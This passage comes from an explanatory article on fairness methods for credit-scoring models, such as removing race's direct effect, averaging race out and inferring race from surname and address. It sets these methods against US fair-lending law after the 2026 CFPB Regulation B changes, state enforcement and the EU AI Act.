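| Gradient penalty on the direct effect | Yes | No |
| Averaging race out | Yes | No |
| Cancelling the effect of postcode | Yes | No |
| Cancelling the total effect of race | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting from background factors (Level 3) | Yes | Yes |

The gradient penalty may leave a slight dependence on race, so the lender should enter the same value in the race field on every new form. A lender that has no racial data and deletes the field can't check whether the model now uses postcode as a proxy for race, because that test requires adding race back into the model.

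### When a lender may ask

The main US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

One exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance with the Act. The lender must tell applicants that answering is optional and that it may not discriminate based on their answers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, the official interpretation of the rules on evaluating applications, bars the lender from using self-test answers to judge creditworthiness.

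Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must request race, ethnicity and sex when someone applies to buy or refinance their main home, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. The applicant may decline, but the lender must then record these traits as far as possible from appearance or surname. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* lists further requirements for certain other home loans and for small-business credit. A May 2026 rule limited the small-business questions on race and ethnicity to broad categories, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

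*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives US credit as an example of a field where demographic information is completely unavailable. That is roughly right for credit cards and car loans, but mortgage lenders have race on file for many applicants.

A lender that has data on race may still not be allowed to train on it. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The 2026 changes to Regulation B, described below, concern other provisions.

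A lender could argue that training with a gradient penalty doesn't consider anyone's race, because the finished model's predictions don't depend on it. A regulator could reply that race helped to choose the weights that decide real applications, and that mortgage lenders must tell applicants they are collecting race to monitor compliance. None of these provisions mentions model training, so a lender that trains on monitoring data is taking a legal risk. The risk isn't worth taking for a simple gradient penalty, since deleting the race field gives nearly the same model, but the data is more useful for averaging.

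### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Lenders without data on race can estimate it. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. The following example of the method uses invented numbers and only two groups.

1. The surname gives the starting odds. If 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, the odds are 40 to 60.
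2. The address changes the odds. Suppose the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. A Black person is then three times as likely as a white person to live there.
3. Multiplying gives odds of 120 to 60, or a 67% chance that the applicant is Black.

The multiplication assumes that, within each race, surname and address are unrelated.

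Errors in inferred race do little harm to the gradient penalty on the direct effect, because the penalty amounts to deleting the race field, however inaccurate that field is.

Errors in the race data harm averaging more. In the interest-rate example, the clerks charged white applicants two points less, and postcode had a correlation of 0.6 with race. Suppose the lender replaces true race with a yes/no guess that is wrong at random for some share of each group, fits the full model, and averages out the guess.

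| Share of guesses that are wrong | Weight left on postcode | Average gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.19 points |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.53 points |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.72 points |

The guess can't account for all of the clerks' discrimination, so the regression attributes some of the rest to postcode, and averaging doesn't remove that part. At 50% accuracy the guess is no better than chance, and the result is the same as deleting race.

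The lender can avoid this by entering the probability of each race instead of a yes/no guess. If the probabilities are accurate for the lender's own applicants at every postcode and salary, the regression recovers the clerks' race term and gives postcode no weight. Surnames must also add information about race that the postcode lacks, or the regression can't separate the effect of race from that of postcode. Census figures are unlikely to give such accurate probabilities, because people who apply for loans differ from their neighbours.

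Cancelling the total effect is even more sensitive to wrong guesses, because the lender uses the guess twice. In the income model, race lowers income by 10 and the lender should add 0.2 to Black applicants' scores. Suppose the groups are the same size and 20% of guesses in each group are wrong.

1. The applicants the lender labels white have an average income of 48, and those it labels Black average 42. The lender therefore estimates the effect of race as 6 instead of 10 and adds 0.12.
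2. It gives the 0.12 to 80% of Black applicants and, by mistake, to 20% of white applicants. The average difference between the groups shrinks by only 0.072.

A gap of 0.128 remains, almost two thirds of the original 0.2. But if the lender measures the gap using the same guesses, both labelled groups have average scores of 0.96 and the gap appears to be zero.

Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make bias look either smaller or larger than it is. It looks larger if the errors depend on income. Suppose half of Black applicants live in a poor area and earn 30, while the other half live in mostly white areas and earn 50, as all white applicants do. Guessing race from address would label only the first half Black and show an income gap of 20, twice the true gap of 10.

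### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and causal effects

US discrimination law has two main theories of liability. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Grabowicz and colleagues express its absence as

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z′),

where y is the decision, x is the set of relevant inputs, and z and z′ are two values of race. For a lender's model, this is a direct effect of zero on every possible form.

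A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others. Under the standard in Regulation B until 2026, a lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains. The closest causal concept is an indirect effect through a variable that nobody has accepted as a resolving variable.

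Both comparisons are approximate. A direct effect exists regardless of intent, but the CFPB now treats intent as the central question under ECOA. If a lender redlines by postcode, the direct effect of race is zero. But under the CFPB's comment on evaluating applications, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it works as a proxy for race and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race. The same postcode weight may therefore be lawful at one lender and unlawful at another, and we can't distinguish the two cases by experimenting on the model.

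A disparate impact claim also doesn't require race to have caused the gap. A plaintiff could point to a gap that is spurious under causal definitions, such as one that arises because a family's region affects both its race and its income.

Business need is a different test from the moral judgement behind a resolving variable. Grabowicz and colleagues note that a company could claim a business need for any input that improves predictions. They also criticize path-specific methods for not limiting how much influence may pass through an accepted variable. In the earlier example where poorer areas really did have more defaults, labelling postcode "fair" would permit its full weight of 0.9, including the 0.6 it picked up from race. If the test of business need also covers whether the lender had a less harmful alternative, it could rule out the 0.6, since averaging produces a model without it.

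Courts may also consider what the developers knew and intended. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that a developer with a wrong causal model could avoid liability if the reasons and methods behind the model were legally acceptable. The developer's beliefs do not affect the result of a causal audit, because they do not change the size of the effect it measures.

### Federal retreat and state action

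Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23 of that year, directing them to give low priority to enforcing it. The CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

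The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The CFPB takes that phrase to refer to intent. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under housing and age-discrimination laws that contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect".

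Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers objected that discrimination claims would become much harder to bring as lenders rely more on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. The objection is strong for neural networks, because a test of intent will miss most cases in which training turns postcode into a proxy for race. The CFPB accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit, though it expects lower compliance costs to benefit others.

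Husch Blackwell notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, which matters most for mortgages, and that private plaintiffs can still try them under ECOA because the federal appeals courts haven't settled whether it allows them. The rule also lets lenders keep estimating applicants' race to monitor their own results.

The rule may not survive legal challenges. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development group challenged it in federal court on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule.

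Several states are moving the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them, and its lawyers call them the most expansive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

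Massachusetts has applied the theory to a lending model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. A requirement that race have zero direct effect would not have removed this input, because college is not a race field.

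### Is a compensating weight disparate treatment?

A lender that adds 12 points for Black applicants to cancel the total effect of race is very probably engaging in disparate treatment under current US law, because two people who submit identical forms get different scores solely because of race. The lender could argue that nobody loses out because of race, since no applicant's score would change had their race been different. But a court would have to take the causal model behind that defence partly on trust, and Regulation B has no exception for it.

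The regulation makes an exception for age that it does not make for race. Under the CFPB's comment on evaluating applications, a statistically sound scoring system may use age directly, as long as applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as younger ones. Any system may also favour applicants aged 62 or over, so a weight that compensates them is lawful.

Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer credit to a disadvantaged group. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Husch Blackwell reports that the rule leaves nonprofit and government-backed programs largely unaffected. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents plaintiffs in the October suit, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change practically ends such programs at for-profit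 lenders.

Methods that score applicants without their race are safer but still open to challenge. The CFPB's comment covers proxies intended to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them, so an opponent could describe the negative weight that cancels postcode's effect as a hidden preference for Black applicants. The lender's best answer would be that the weight only offsets postcode's effect on income and applies equally to white applicants in poor areas.

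In a related argument, the Mortgage Bankers Association claims that New Jersey's disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is a real difficulty for a lender whose only remedy is a compensating weight, but less of one for a lender that can average race out, because applicants with identical forms then get the same score.

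The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in employment law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the majority accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. By analogy, a lender is in a stronger legal position if it averages race out while designing a model than if it adjusts scores after seeing which group they favour. Courts have not confirmed that this analogy applies to credit models.

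### The European Union

EU law is stricter about collecting data on race but more explicit about using it to correct bias. Wang and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts the collection of data revealing racial or ethnic origin. European lenders will therefore often have no such data to train on.

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 10 of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period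 ends.

Training with a gradient penalty or averaging race out seems to fit this permission, because the lender needs race only while it builds and tests the model. A compensating weight fits badly, because the lender would have to collect the race of every new applicant the model scored.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with December 2, 2027 as the latest start date for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would also extend the permission to use sensitive data for bias correction to AI systems that are not high-risk.
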